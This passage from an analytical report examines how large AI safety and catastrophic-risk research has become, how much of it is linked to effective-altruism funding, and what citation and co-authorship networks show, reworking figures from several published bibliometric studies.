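Here S is the number of safety papers in a year and f is the fraction of them about existential risk. E is the number of AI papers already in the catastrophic-risk literature, and O is the number of other papers in it. The formula doesn't include the total number of AI papers, which is the denominator of every percentage in the conference study.

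For 2023, S is 101. If the catastrophic-risk literature had 150 documents that year and 38 were about AI, then E is 38 and O is 112. In 2025, S is 744. The table shows what would happen to AI's share if E and O stayed the same and no paper appeared in both collections:

| Fraction of safety papers about existential risk | AI's share in 2023 | AI's share in 2025 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 25% | 25% |
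| 5% | 28% | 40% |
| 50% | 44% | 79% |

The same rise in conference papers is compatible with no change or with AI coming to dominate the field, depending on f, which nobody has measured. The 5% row is close to the proportion of papers in the six subfields most obviously connected to catastrophe, but a paper's topic doesn't show what its authors had in mind.

The calculation also assumes that f doesn't change, but it may well have fallen as newcomers joined the field to work on ordinary engineering problems. If 20% of safety papers in 2023 and 5% in 2025 were about existential risk, the number of existential-risk papers would have risen only from about 20 to 37, although the total number of safety papers increased more than sevenfold.

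Research on other hazards may also have grown. If O doubled to 224 by 2025, AI's share in the 5% row would be 25% that year, slightly lower than in 2023. Most of the conference papers probably wouldn't qualify for Jehn and colleagues' collection, because technical papers rarely use either of its search terms.

AI's share still seems more likely to have risen modestly since 2023 than to have fallen. Extinction from AI became a subject of public debate that year, which gave philosophers, lawyers and political scientists a reason to write about it in the field's vocabulary. The pandemics cluster, which grew suddenly in 2020, has probably shrunk as interest in COVID-19 has faded, and that would raise AI's share even if the number of AI papers stayed the same.

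## Do the AI papers come from EA-funded institutions?

Most recent AI safety papers have no known tie to EA donors. About one in twenty of those accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 credits Open Philanthropy. But in a 2020 database limited to papers motivated by the dangers of very powerful AI, most of the technical papers came from a small number of safety organisations.

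Nobody appears to have counted the funders of the AI papers in the catastrophic-risk literature itself. The best evidence on these papers is about who wrote them.

### Authors in the catastrophic-risk literature

Jehn and colleagues found that many of the field's most prolific authors work at ALLFED, GCRI, CSER or the former FHI, all of which have ties to the EA movement. Seth Baum of GCRI and David Denkenberger of ALLFED have published the most. Most of the prolific authors write about food security, not AI, so this finding is weaker support for the founder explanation than it seems. The main exception is Baum, who dominates the foundations cluster. Milan Ćirković, who co-edited the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, has published in both the foundations and AI clusters.

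To measure how concentrated authorship is in each cluster, the team divided the number of different authors by the number of documents. A cluster of ten papers would have 0.2 authors per document if the same two people wrote all of them, and 2 if a different pair wrote each one. In the foundations cluster, and even more in the food security cluster, a small group wrote most of the documents. The team did not find this in the AI cluster or any of the others.

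The ratio is crude because it also depends on team size. If the same two senior researchers wrote all ten papers in a cluster but added a new student each time, the cluster would have 12 authors and a ratio of 1.2. Counting how many documents each author published avoids this problem, and Jehn and colleagues report that it gives the same pattern.

Authorship is most concentrated in the cluster on how to feed people after disasters such as a nuclear winter. A small group with EA ties seems to have written much of that literature. If EA donors had produced AI's lead simply by paying a few institutes to write about AI, authorship should be most concentrated in the AI cluster instead.

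This is evidence against only the simplest version of the founder argument. A donor can fund fifty people at twenty universities, and by the end of 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted more than five times as much for risks from AI as for projects on global catastrophic risks. The AI cluster also includes papers on government bureaucracy and the legal status of robots, which raise its author count, so a small group could still have written most of the papers about extinction.

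Some of the prolific authors' work on AI may also be in other clusters. *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles*, a ranking based on TERRA, lists Baum first and includes a paper on when AI might reach human level as an example of his research.

### Organisations and funders behind the conference papers

The evidence about funding is more direct for the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The team that counted them also searched their full texts for the names of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. It looked at the first page and the acknowledgements, then used a language model to check whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

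The team could retrieve about 2,300 of the papers, and about 600 of these (26%) had a confirmed link to a name on the list. The share was 56% in 2019 (5 of 9 papers) and 16% in 2026 (150 of 954).

There were only nine papers in 2019, so one more or one fewer linked paper would have changed that year's share by 11 percentage points. The 95% Wilson intervals are 27% to 81% for 2019 and 14% to 18% for 2026. They don't overlap, so the share probably did fall, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. Combining all the years before 2026 gives a more reliable comparison. The share roughly halved, from a third of papers in those years (about 450 of 1,350) to a sixth in 2026.

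Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers linked to the listed organisations and funders increased from 5 to 150 a year, while the number with no known link increased from 4 to 804. Papers with no known link therefore account for about 85% of the growth.

A paper's link to the list is also a poor sign of EA funding, because the list includes company labs. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. These labs are hard to classify because a lab can have founders or early investors from the EA movement and still pay for its research with commercial money.

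The team also named a lead organisation for each linked paper where it could. The three that led the most were:

- MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, with 48 papers
- Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46
- Google DeepMind, with 42

Mila's figure is probably too high because the team applied a looser standard to non-commercial organisations. The team credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored, but credited DeepMind only with papers that its own authors led.

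The acknowledgements are better evidence of EA money. Open Philanthropy appears in 120 papers, about 5% of the total and a fifth of those with any link. The next philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, which is also part of the EA movement, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. Together, the three appear in at most 6% of all papers.

All these figures are lower bounds. The team estimates that it missed around 10% of the links to organisations, for example when authors thanked a mentor deep in an appendix. Including these would raise the overall share only from 26% to about 29%.

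The search could have missed many of the grants. If an EA donor pays for a fellowship, the fellow may thank the programme without naming the donor. Papers from 2026 may also credit Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving, which a search for the old name would miss. The true share of papers that Open Philanthropy supported could easily be two or three times the 5% that credit it. But for the share to reach half, Open Philanthropy would have to have supported nearly ten times as many papers as credit it. Indirect grants and authors forgetting to name the donor seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

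### Which institutions publish the most?

Large research institutions rank highest in the Emerging Technology Observatory's much broader count. Carnegie Mellon University published 646 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, Tsinghua University 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences 494. None of the three grew out of the EA movement, although individual researchers at any of them could have an EA grant.

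Carnegie Mellon has just over 1% of the roughly 56,000 articles, and the three institutions together have at most 3%. The combined share may be lower because, as ETO's *Documentation* explains, an article counts once for every organisation with an author on it. A paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua would therefore appear in both totals.

ETO's broad definition partly explains this ranking. It includes subjects that are common in any large computer science department, but leaves out much of the philosophy and policy research that institutes like FHI, CSER and GCRI publish. It therefore adds many papers from big universities and excludes some from the institutes most likely to have EA funding.

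An institution's size also affects its rank. A university with hundreds of AI researchers will publish more safety papers, under almost any definition, than an institute with twenty people who work on nothing else. ETO says that the leading producers include American universities already known for AI, such as Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. But the ranking doesn't just reflect the amount of AI research, because Chinese authors are less common in safety research than in AI research overall. The count also covers only articles with an English title or abstract, so Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences may publish more safety research than it shows.

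A narrower definition would probably change which institutions rank highest, but it might not make EA-funded institutions the main source of the papers. In the conference count, which used a much narrower definition, about three-quarters of the safety papers had no known link to a safety organisation or funder.

### The narrower picture in 2020

An older database comes closer to isolating research motivated by fear of a catastrophe. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) collected research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society drastically. They included a paper only if concern about the safety of such AI motivated it, and left out papers that someone would probably have written anyway, for instance to make today's image classifiers more reliable.

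They also listed 17 organisations that worked at least partly on this problem, including FHI, CSER, GCRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, as well as DeepMind and OpenAI. They usually linked a paper to an organisation if an author listed the organisation as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged funding from it.

For 2019, the database has 92 technical papers, not counting blog posts, and 73 of them (79%) are linked to one of the 17 organisations. For 2020, the figure is 50 out of 82 (61%). These are much higher shares than in the recent conference papers:

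| Papers | Year | Type of link | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Riedel and Deibel, technical papers | 2019 | One of 17 safety organisations | 73 of 92 | 79% |
| Riedel and Deibel, technical papers | 2020 | One of 17 safety organisations | 50 of 82 | 61% |
| Conference safety papers | 2019 | Listed organisation or funder | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Conference safety papers | 2026 | Listed organisation or funder | 150 of 954 | 16% |
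| Conference safety papers | 2019–2026 | Credit to Open Philanthropy | 120 of about 2,300 | 5% |

The 79% is almost certainly too high, because Riedel and Deibel asked the organisations for lists of their work but found papers from independent researchers and most university departments mainly through review articles. They say they aimed for full coverage only of the 17 organisations, since one purpose of the database was to help donors compare them.

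In a comment on the database, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave an example of the effect this can have. Dan Hendrycks was the first author of two papers that came out in the same year. The database included the one with DeepMind co-authors but not the other, which had four times as many citations. Riedel agreed that the method favoured safety organisations, and added that it probably favoured the small ones most because they tended to answer emails.

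The two also disagreed about the rule itself. Riedel thought Hendrycks's papers were borderline and would probably have appeared even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt replied that most of the included papers from CHAI and DeepMind would fail the same test. Steinhardt also warned that people who try to judge motives may end up relying on an organisation's reputation, and Riedel accepted that this could happen. If it did, the link that the database seems to show between safety research and safety organisations is partly a result of how the papers were selected.

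Newer work has the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared research on AI ethics with research on AI safety. For ethics, they took every paper from two specialist conferences. Safety had no equivalent conferences, so they added papers from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers to an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work, for a total of 1,780. If the earlier collection was the set of 383 papers behind *AI Safety for Everyone*, nearly four-fifths of the new one came from sources chosen in advance. That is reasonable for studying which topics the two fields share, but it means the collection can't be used to estimate how much safety research the prominent labs produce.

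Even allowing for this bias, the older and newer figures are fairly consistent. Around 2019, a small body of research was motivated by the dangers of very powerful AI, and much of it came from specialist organisations, several with strong EA ties. Safety research has since become far larger, and most of the newer work is by people with no known connection to those organisations. The conference count includes only 9 safety papers for 2019, while Riedel and Deibel counted 92 technical papers alone for that year, so much of the earlier research must have been outside the three conferences or outside the newer count's definition.

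The early core fits the founder explanation, and the later growth fits the view that outsiders joined as the evidence for taking AI seriously improved. But many of those outsiders may be working on ordinary engineering problems, in which case papers about extinction could still come mostly from EA-funded researchers. The conference team's public data include each paper's subfield and its known organisations and funders, so someone could check whether EA links are more common in, for example, research on deceptive models than in research on adversarial robustness.

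### What affiliations hide

University-level records can hide EA-funded institutes. OpenAlex credits FHI's papers to Oxford and CSER's to Cambridge, so neither institute appears by name in Jehn and colleagues' list of the main institutions in the catastrophic-risk literature. The effect could be large for AI safety too. Riedel and Deibel name CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors to technical research in their database. A list of universities would show CHAI as Berkeley and FHI as Oxford, and a reader could easily mistake their work for evidence that AI safety had spread to ordinary academic departments.

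Company research can be missing from publication databases altogether. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, so they collected them from the company's website. Their sample has 795 papers on AI safety and reliability from six American universities and 383 from five companies. The team chose these eleven institutions in advance and included no independent non-profits, so the sample can't show what share of all safety research comes from universities.

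Strauss and colleagues also gave each author only one affiliation when they divided credit for a paper. If an author listed several, they gave priority to the eleven institutions, so someone who worked at both Stanford and a small EA-funded institute would count only for Stanford. This rule makes sense for comparing universities with companies, but it would work badly for finding EA money.

Fellowships also make it harder to tell from affiliations which papers had EA funding. *What holds AI safety together?* examines 200 hand-picked safety papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. In the comments, one reader points out that MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers, and that programmes like it borrow mentors from other institutions. The post's authors agree that fellows might give their graduate school as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they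 are. A doctoral student could work on a paper for months with an EA-funded stipend and mentor, and be listed only under, say, the University of Toronto.

Affiliation records can also change between releases of the same database. In an earlier version of ETO's AI safety page, which covers 2017 to 2022, American authors contributed to 11,170 articles, or 36% of the total. In the version for 2019 to 2024, they contributed to 11,829, or 21%. On the earlier page, American output grew by 181% over the period. If that growth was steady, Americans published about 8,800 articles from 2019 to 2022, which leaves about 3,000 for 2023 and 2024 combined. American output would have had to fall to half its 2022 level while the field was growing rapidly.

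A change in the data is a more likely explanation. ETO says the newer release has more accurate affiliation information. It also warns that articles with no affiliation count towards the overall total but may be missing from the figures for countries and organisations. Carnegie Mellon came first in both versions, so its lead is probably more reliable than the exact figure of 646.

Acknowledgements are also incomplete, partly because some funders don't ask for them. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, one of the 17 organisations in the 2020 database, doesn't require the researchers it supports to mention it. Riedel and Deibel warn that the papers they could link to the initiative reflect only part of what it does.

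One person could check the AI cluster of the catastrophic-risk literature for EA funding in a week or two. The cluster has roughly 280 documents, and Jehn and colleagues have published the list. For each paper, the person would record every author's institute as well as the university, and any funder listed. Doing the same for the climate cluster would show whether EA funding is more common behind the AI papers or just common throughout the field.

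## Do citations and co-authorship show a closed community or many disciplines?

Citations and co-authorship can reveal ties that affiliations hide, because authors can leave out a funder or list only a university but have to name their co-authors and sources. Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community", whose community-building and research reinforce each other. They studied places such as web forums and career advice services, which is a good way to learn how a community works but can't show how much AI research takes place outside it.

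### The most-cited works

Jehn and colleagues looked for the most influential works on catastrophic risk by citation count and by OpenAlex's relevance score. Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book he edited with Ćirković, and Ord's *The Precipice* stand out. *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them.

Bostrom wrote or co-edited three of these four works, and Ord worked at the institute Bostrom founded, so the most-cited texts come from a very small circle. But only *Superintelligence* is mainly about AI. The 2002 paper and the 2008 book contain little about AI, and Ord also covers asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars, nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and global authoritarianism. Someone who cites one of the other three works may have no interest in AI.

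*The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021), a review of research on the moral status of machines, illustrates how much one book can distort a citation count. A 2014 work by Bostrom, almost certainly *Superintelligence*, had 2,513 citations on Google Scholar, while all the other works in the review had 5,992 combined. Including Bostrom's work raises the share of citations that go to works in philosophy or ethics from about 35% to 54%. These shares classify the cited works by discipline, so they don't show which disciplines the citations came from.

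There seems to be no published breakdown of which disciplines cite *Superintelligence*. Rankless' *Nick Bostrom*, a profile based on OpenAlex data, lists space science, neuroethics and philosophy as subjects whose papers often cite Bostrom, but it covers his 47 papers and not the book. The page also probably shows the same figures twice, because the numbers beside the citing subjects (22, 13 and 4) are identical to those for the subjects of his own papers. Someone could make a breakdown by downloading the list of works that cite the book and sorting them by field.

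### What a citation means

Even a good breakdown would mix supporters with critics, because citation counts don't distinguish between them. Goertzel (2015), for example, finds what Bostrom and Yudkowsky say about AI risk logical but argues that they confuse what is possible with what is likely. Jehn and colleagues' collection also contains papers about effective altruism, many of them critical. Gabriel (2017) discusses the objection that the movement pays too little attention to changing institutions.

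Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh roughly measured how often references between AI safety and AI ethics are hostile. In a newer version of their comparison of the two fields, they had a language model read the full text of the papers and score how each one treats the other field. Among ethics papers that refer to AI safety, 5.5% reject its framing of the problem outright, compared with 0.9% of safety papers that refer to ethics. Most references in both directions are passing mentions, so a citation usually shows little more than that an author knows of the other field.

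The lack of a citation is ambiguous too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, turned some of the early philosophical worries into engineering questions by setting out five technical research problems. About 5,000 papers on Google Scholar cite it, according to a commenter on *What holds AI safety together?*. An engineer who cites it for a definition of reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend) may never have read Bostrom, but is still working on a problem that Bostrom's readers helped to define. Counting direct citations of *Superintelligence* would miss this kind of influence.

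### Shared references between clusters

Jehn and colleagues also compared the reference lists of whole clusters. The foundations cluster has the two largest overlaps, with AI and with climate change, and it also shares many references with food security. The remaining, smaller clusters each overlap most with a cluster other than foundations, which suggests that not every branch of the field depends mainly on its founders.

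Cluster size could explain part of this. Suppose a cluster of 100 papers has a total overlap of 55 with an AI cluster of 276 papers and 30 with a foundations cluster of 100. The AI total is larger because it adds up far more pairs of papers. The average overlap per pair is about 0.002 with AI and 0.003 with foundations, so the cluster is more closely linked to foundations.

A few famous works could also account for much of the overlap between AI and foundations. The team gave less weight to a shared reference the more often the collection cites it, which stops Bostrom's 2002 paper from making any two documents look very similar. But the weighting doesn't stop that paper from dominating the total for two clusters:

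overlap from one reference = (a × b) / n

Here a and b are the numbers of documents in the two clusters that cite the work, and n is the number that cite it in the whole collection. If 250 documents cite Bostrom's paper, including 100 in the AI cluster and 50 in the foundations cluster, it adds 20 to the overlap. A report cited by only one paper in each cluster adds 0.5, so 40 such reports would add as much as Bostrom's paper.

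People often cite Bostrom for a definition of existential risk, and Jehn and colleagues think this is the likely reason later papers link back to the foundations cluster. They add that many fields mention catastrophic risk only as a point for discussion. A lawyer who cites Bostrom's definition doesn't necessarily accept his views on AI.

For climate change, a shared subject may be part of the explanation. The foundations cluster includes Beard and colleagues (2021) on how climate change contributes to catastrophic risk, and Baum and colleagues (2013) on what would happen if a social collapse interrupted solar geoengineering. Both papers would naturally cite some of the same climate research as papers in the climate cluster.

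The best evidence that research depends on the founders comes from work on food security. Jehn and colleagues write that works in the foundations cluster directly inspired food security research. Most of its later papers build on two from 2015, and Seth Baum, the dominant author in the foundations cluster, was the first author of one of them. Jehn and colleagues don't make a similar claim about the AI cluster.

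A simple test of how much of the AI overlap comes from definitions would be to delete the five or ten most-cited works from every reference list in the public data and recalculate the overlaps. If the link between AI and foundations mostly disappeared, the two clusters would share little beyond a few standard texts. If it stayed strong, AI authors would be drawing on a much wider range of the founders' work, although some might be citing it to criticise it.

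Climate change is also the cluster most evenly connected to all the others. Jehn and colleagues call it "a kind of connective tissue" between ideas about catastrophic risk and general research on risk. AI also comes up in many clusters, but its references lean more towards foundations. This fits the view that AI research stayed closer to the field's origins, though papers citing the same few definitions could also produce the pattern.

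### Journals, countries and authors

AI and foundations look more separate when papers are compared by journal. No journal covers the whole field. *Futures* and *AI & Society* publish many of the papers, but Jehn and colleagues report that *Futures* appears only in the foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* only in the AI and "Reasoning and risk" clusters.

*Futures* has published papers in at least two of the clusters, not only in foundations. Volume 102 contains Avin and colleagues' classification of catastrophic risks, which is in foundations, and a paper by Aicardi and colleagues, which is in the review's "Reasoning and risk" cluster. The chart probably shows only the most common journals in each cluster. The broad pattern could still be right, since a few such papers wouldn't change it.

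Papers in *AI & Society* reach readers outside existential-risk research, but their authors may still work within the field. Bostrom, for example, co-wrote *Racing to the precipice*, which appeared there. The journal also publishes on subjects far from extinction, and it supplied 4% of the items in Harris and Anthis's review of the moral status of machines. The most common disciplines among the scholars in that review were philosophy or ethics, law, computing, and communication or media. This is reasonable evidence that the part of the AI cluster about digital minds draws on many disciplines, but not much evidence about the part on extinction.

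By other measures, the whole field is fairly narrow. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications. About 75% of authors are men, judging by their first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Jehn and colleagues report the largest gender imbalance in food security, where about 85% of authors are men, so the imbalance is not specific to AI research.

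### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Co-authorship is easier to interpret than citation, because people rarely write a paper with someone whose work they reject. The largest co-authorship study in this report, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examines whether AI safety researchers collaborate with AI ethics researchers, who mostly study harms such as discrimination and surveillance.

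The researchers collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or trustworthy AI. The 2025 editions of ICML and NeurIPS were not yet available. A search for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords reduced the total to 11,831 papers. A language model then removed those that were not mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442.

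The second step was necessary because the keywords also matched many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers that the team had labelled by hand, the safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but also flagged 41% of the papers they should have excluded. The ethics keywords caught 80% of the ethics papers and wrongly flagged 56% of the others. The language model did much better, agreeing closely with two human readers on a sample of 120 decisions.

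Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the number of all keywords it matched. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They combined each author's paper scores in the same way, and left authors with only one paper out of the network, which excluded 78% of the authors, including many newcomers.

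In the resulting network of 4,564 people, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. If the two groups were the same size and people chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50%, so the separation looks large.

Part of it, though, comes from how the method labels authors. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject. That description can't be quite right, because under their scoring rule anyone who has co-written an ethics paper can't be a pure safety author. Pure safety authors and pure ethics authors could therefore never share a paper, and the figure would be 100%. The calculation must also include the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, presumably by assigning each to one side.

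Roytburg and Miller's other percentages support this reading. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are with other ethics researchers. That implies about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the groups. Collaborations within a group therefore make up 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83.1%, which works only if everyone belongs to one of two groups.

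If two people write one paper together and one paper each with somebody else, their joint paper is half of the evidence for each person's label, so they will often get the same label however they came to work together. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling removes this built-in similarity along with any real preference for one's own field. Labeling each author using only the papers that the pair did not write together would be fairer. The separation would probably remain, but it would be smaller.

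### How fragile are the links?

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of these chains pass through the best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people. Their study claims that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but the table behind this claim seems to be about authors, not papers.

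They compared this with two baselines. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was 86.4%. When they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of co-authors the same, it was 77.0%. Almost all of the concentration therefore remains when the labels are shuffled. A few very well-connected people account for most of the connections between groups in this network, whichever two groups we choose.

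The distances between authors also show a weaker divide than the headline figures. This table gives the percentage of pairs that a chain of a given length can connect:

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If field labels were assigned at random, 21.5% of mixed pairs would be within five steps of each other. The actual figure is 16.9%, which shows some separation. But a safety author and an ethics author are more likely to be within five steps of each other than two ethics authors are. By seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average for same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

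Roytburg and Miller kept the 5% and 85% figures in the abstract of the version published in July 2026, but dropped a sentence saying that removing a few authors or papers would dramatically increase segregation. The cut was sensible, because removing the 100 best-connected authors raises the share of collaborations within a field only from 83.1% to 85.8%.

None of this tests whether safety researchers form an EA circle. The safety keywords include "existential risk" but also "interpretability", "jailbreaking" and even "validation", so many of these authors probably work on ordinary reliability problems. The study also covers only conferences about computing and its effects on society, where we wouldn't expect to find many of the philosophers and lawyers who write about catastrophic risk.

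### A network of 200 papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science doctoral students, uses a much smaller set of papers, closer to what safety researchers themselves consider important. Over 95% of the 1,815 authors belong to one connected network, and so do 95.6% of the 363 institutions. The paper describes AI safety as a "trading zone", where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

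Elite universities are the most central institutions by eigenvector centrality, which is high when an institution's partners are themselves well connected. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but rank much lower, because more of their collaboration is internal. The students also calculated assortativity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when institutions tend to work with others of the same type. It was 0.087, so a university in this network is only slightly more likely to work with another university than chance would predict.

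Authors who list different affiliations on different papers provide many of the connections. They are fewer than 10% of all the authors but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career, often between a university and a company.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it seems because there are about nine distinct authors for every paper, and long author lists connect people very quickly. A paper with 50 authors creates 1,225 links, compared with one link for a paper with two authors. The students gave each link on a long paper less weight, but that doesn't affect whether two people are in the same network. They also had no comparison field to show whether 95% is unusual, though they have considered using another area of computer science or research on making AI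 more capable.

Several commenters objected to the hand-picked corpus. The students started from landmark papers and followed X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and prominent researchers' publications. They then checked their choices against four reading lists, including LessWrong's best posts and recommendations from CHAI, the Berkeley centre. One commenter said this method studies what a particular group treats as its canon, and that the choice of papers shapes the conclusions. Another estimated that adding everything from the fellowship programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500 papers.

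The students replied that every purposive sample is opinionated and that they had published the list to invite this kind of criticism. They had worried that a keyword search would distort a fragmented field, but agreed that a larger, less selective corpus would be an important check. They had also considered adding citations, but decided against it because recent papers have had less time to be cited and because a citation is harder to interpret than a joint paper.

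A canon taken partly from LessWrong probably includes too many authors with EA ties. Universities are central despite this bias, which is some evidence against the field being a few closed institutes. However, some fellows list only their university, which could cancel out this evidence, and nobody has checked how many of the 1,815 authors do so.

### Shared topics, separate papers

Safety and ethics researchers can also work on the same problems without working together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and found these topics in both:

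- how to explain what an AI system is doing
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- systems that fail when conditions change
- malicious use
- how to learn what people value

Researchers in the two fields often study the same topic for different reasons. Ethics researchers study explanations partly so that someone refused a loan, for example, can challenge the decision. Safety researchers more often study them to monitor and control a model. But words about racial disparity and injustice appear almost exclusively in the ethics papers, and words about catastrophic risk in the safety papers.

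The newer version of the study also reports that 95.4% of the papers are "disengaged" from the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the language model only scored how much each paper discussed the other field and combined ideas from both. A paper about a faster way to detect corrupted data would count as disengaged even if it left out ethics only because ethics wasn't relevant.

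The scores are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their scores initially agreed only moderately with the model's on engagement, and less on integration. Agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement is not an independent check.

Of the 163 papers that engaged in some way, 59 tried to connect the fields and 32 attacked the other side. These two groups covered similar topics. About a third of the papers in each dealt with how to give AI systems human values, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. None dealt with robustness against attacks, a common topic among the disengaged papers.

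### When the choice of papers decides the answer

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew most of their safety papers from 35 labs and researchers chosen in advance. Their collection therefore can't be used to test whether safety research is concentrated in a few labs, because it would look concentrated either way.

If those sources supplied 1,397 of the 1,780 papers, the collection would look the same for fields of very different sizes:

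| Safety papers in the whole field | Real share from the 35 sources | Their share of the collection |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 70% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 28% | 78% |
| 20,000 | 7% | 78% |

The last column never changes because it depends only on where the researchers looked. Collecting more papers from the same 35 sources would raise it further. The ethics collection has the same limitation, because all of its papers came from two conferences.

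Other selection methods have milder versions of this problem. Jehn and colleagues kept documents that share references, so those documents were bound to look fairly well connected. The doctoral students searched partly in places where safety researchers gather online. Roytburg and Miller chose papers by venue and subject, regardless of who wrote them, which makes their collection the best of these for studying collaboration. But their approach relied on a definition of safety so broad that the collection reveals little about people who fear extinction.

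The students found that almost everyone is in one network, while Roytburg and Miller found that most collaboration stays within safety or ethics. These results are compatible. If 50 safety researchers all work with one another, 50 ethics researchers do the same, and one member of each group writes a joint paper, all 100 people are in a single connected network with only one link between the groups.

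Both co-authorship studies found that a few well-connected people link the groups, and the students' network has universities at its centre. Neither study shows how many disciplines are involved. A researcher at Berkeley could be a computer scientist, a lawyer or a philosopher, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the disciplinary make-up of the two fields and the influence of funding to future work. Broad AI safety research is clearly not one closed circle. For the smaller set of papers about extinction, the evidence for a closed circle is mostly that authors cite the same few books, and many may have cited them only for a definition.
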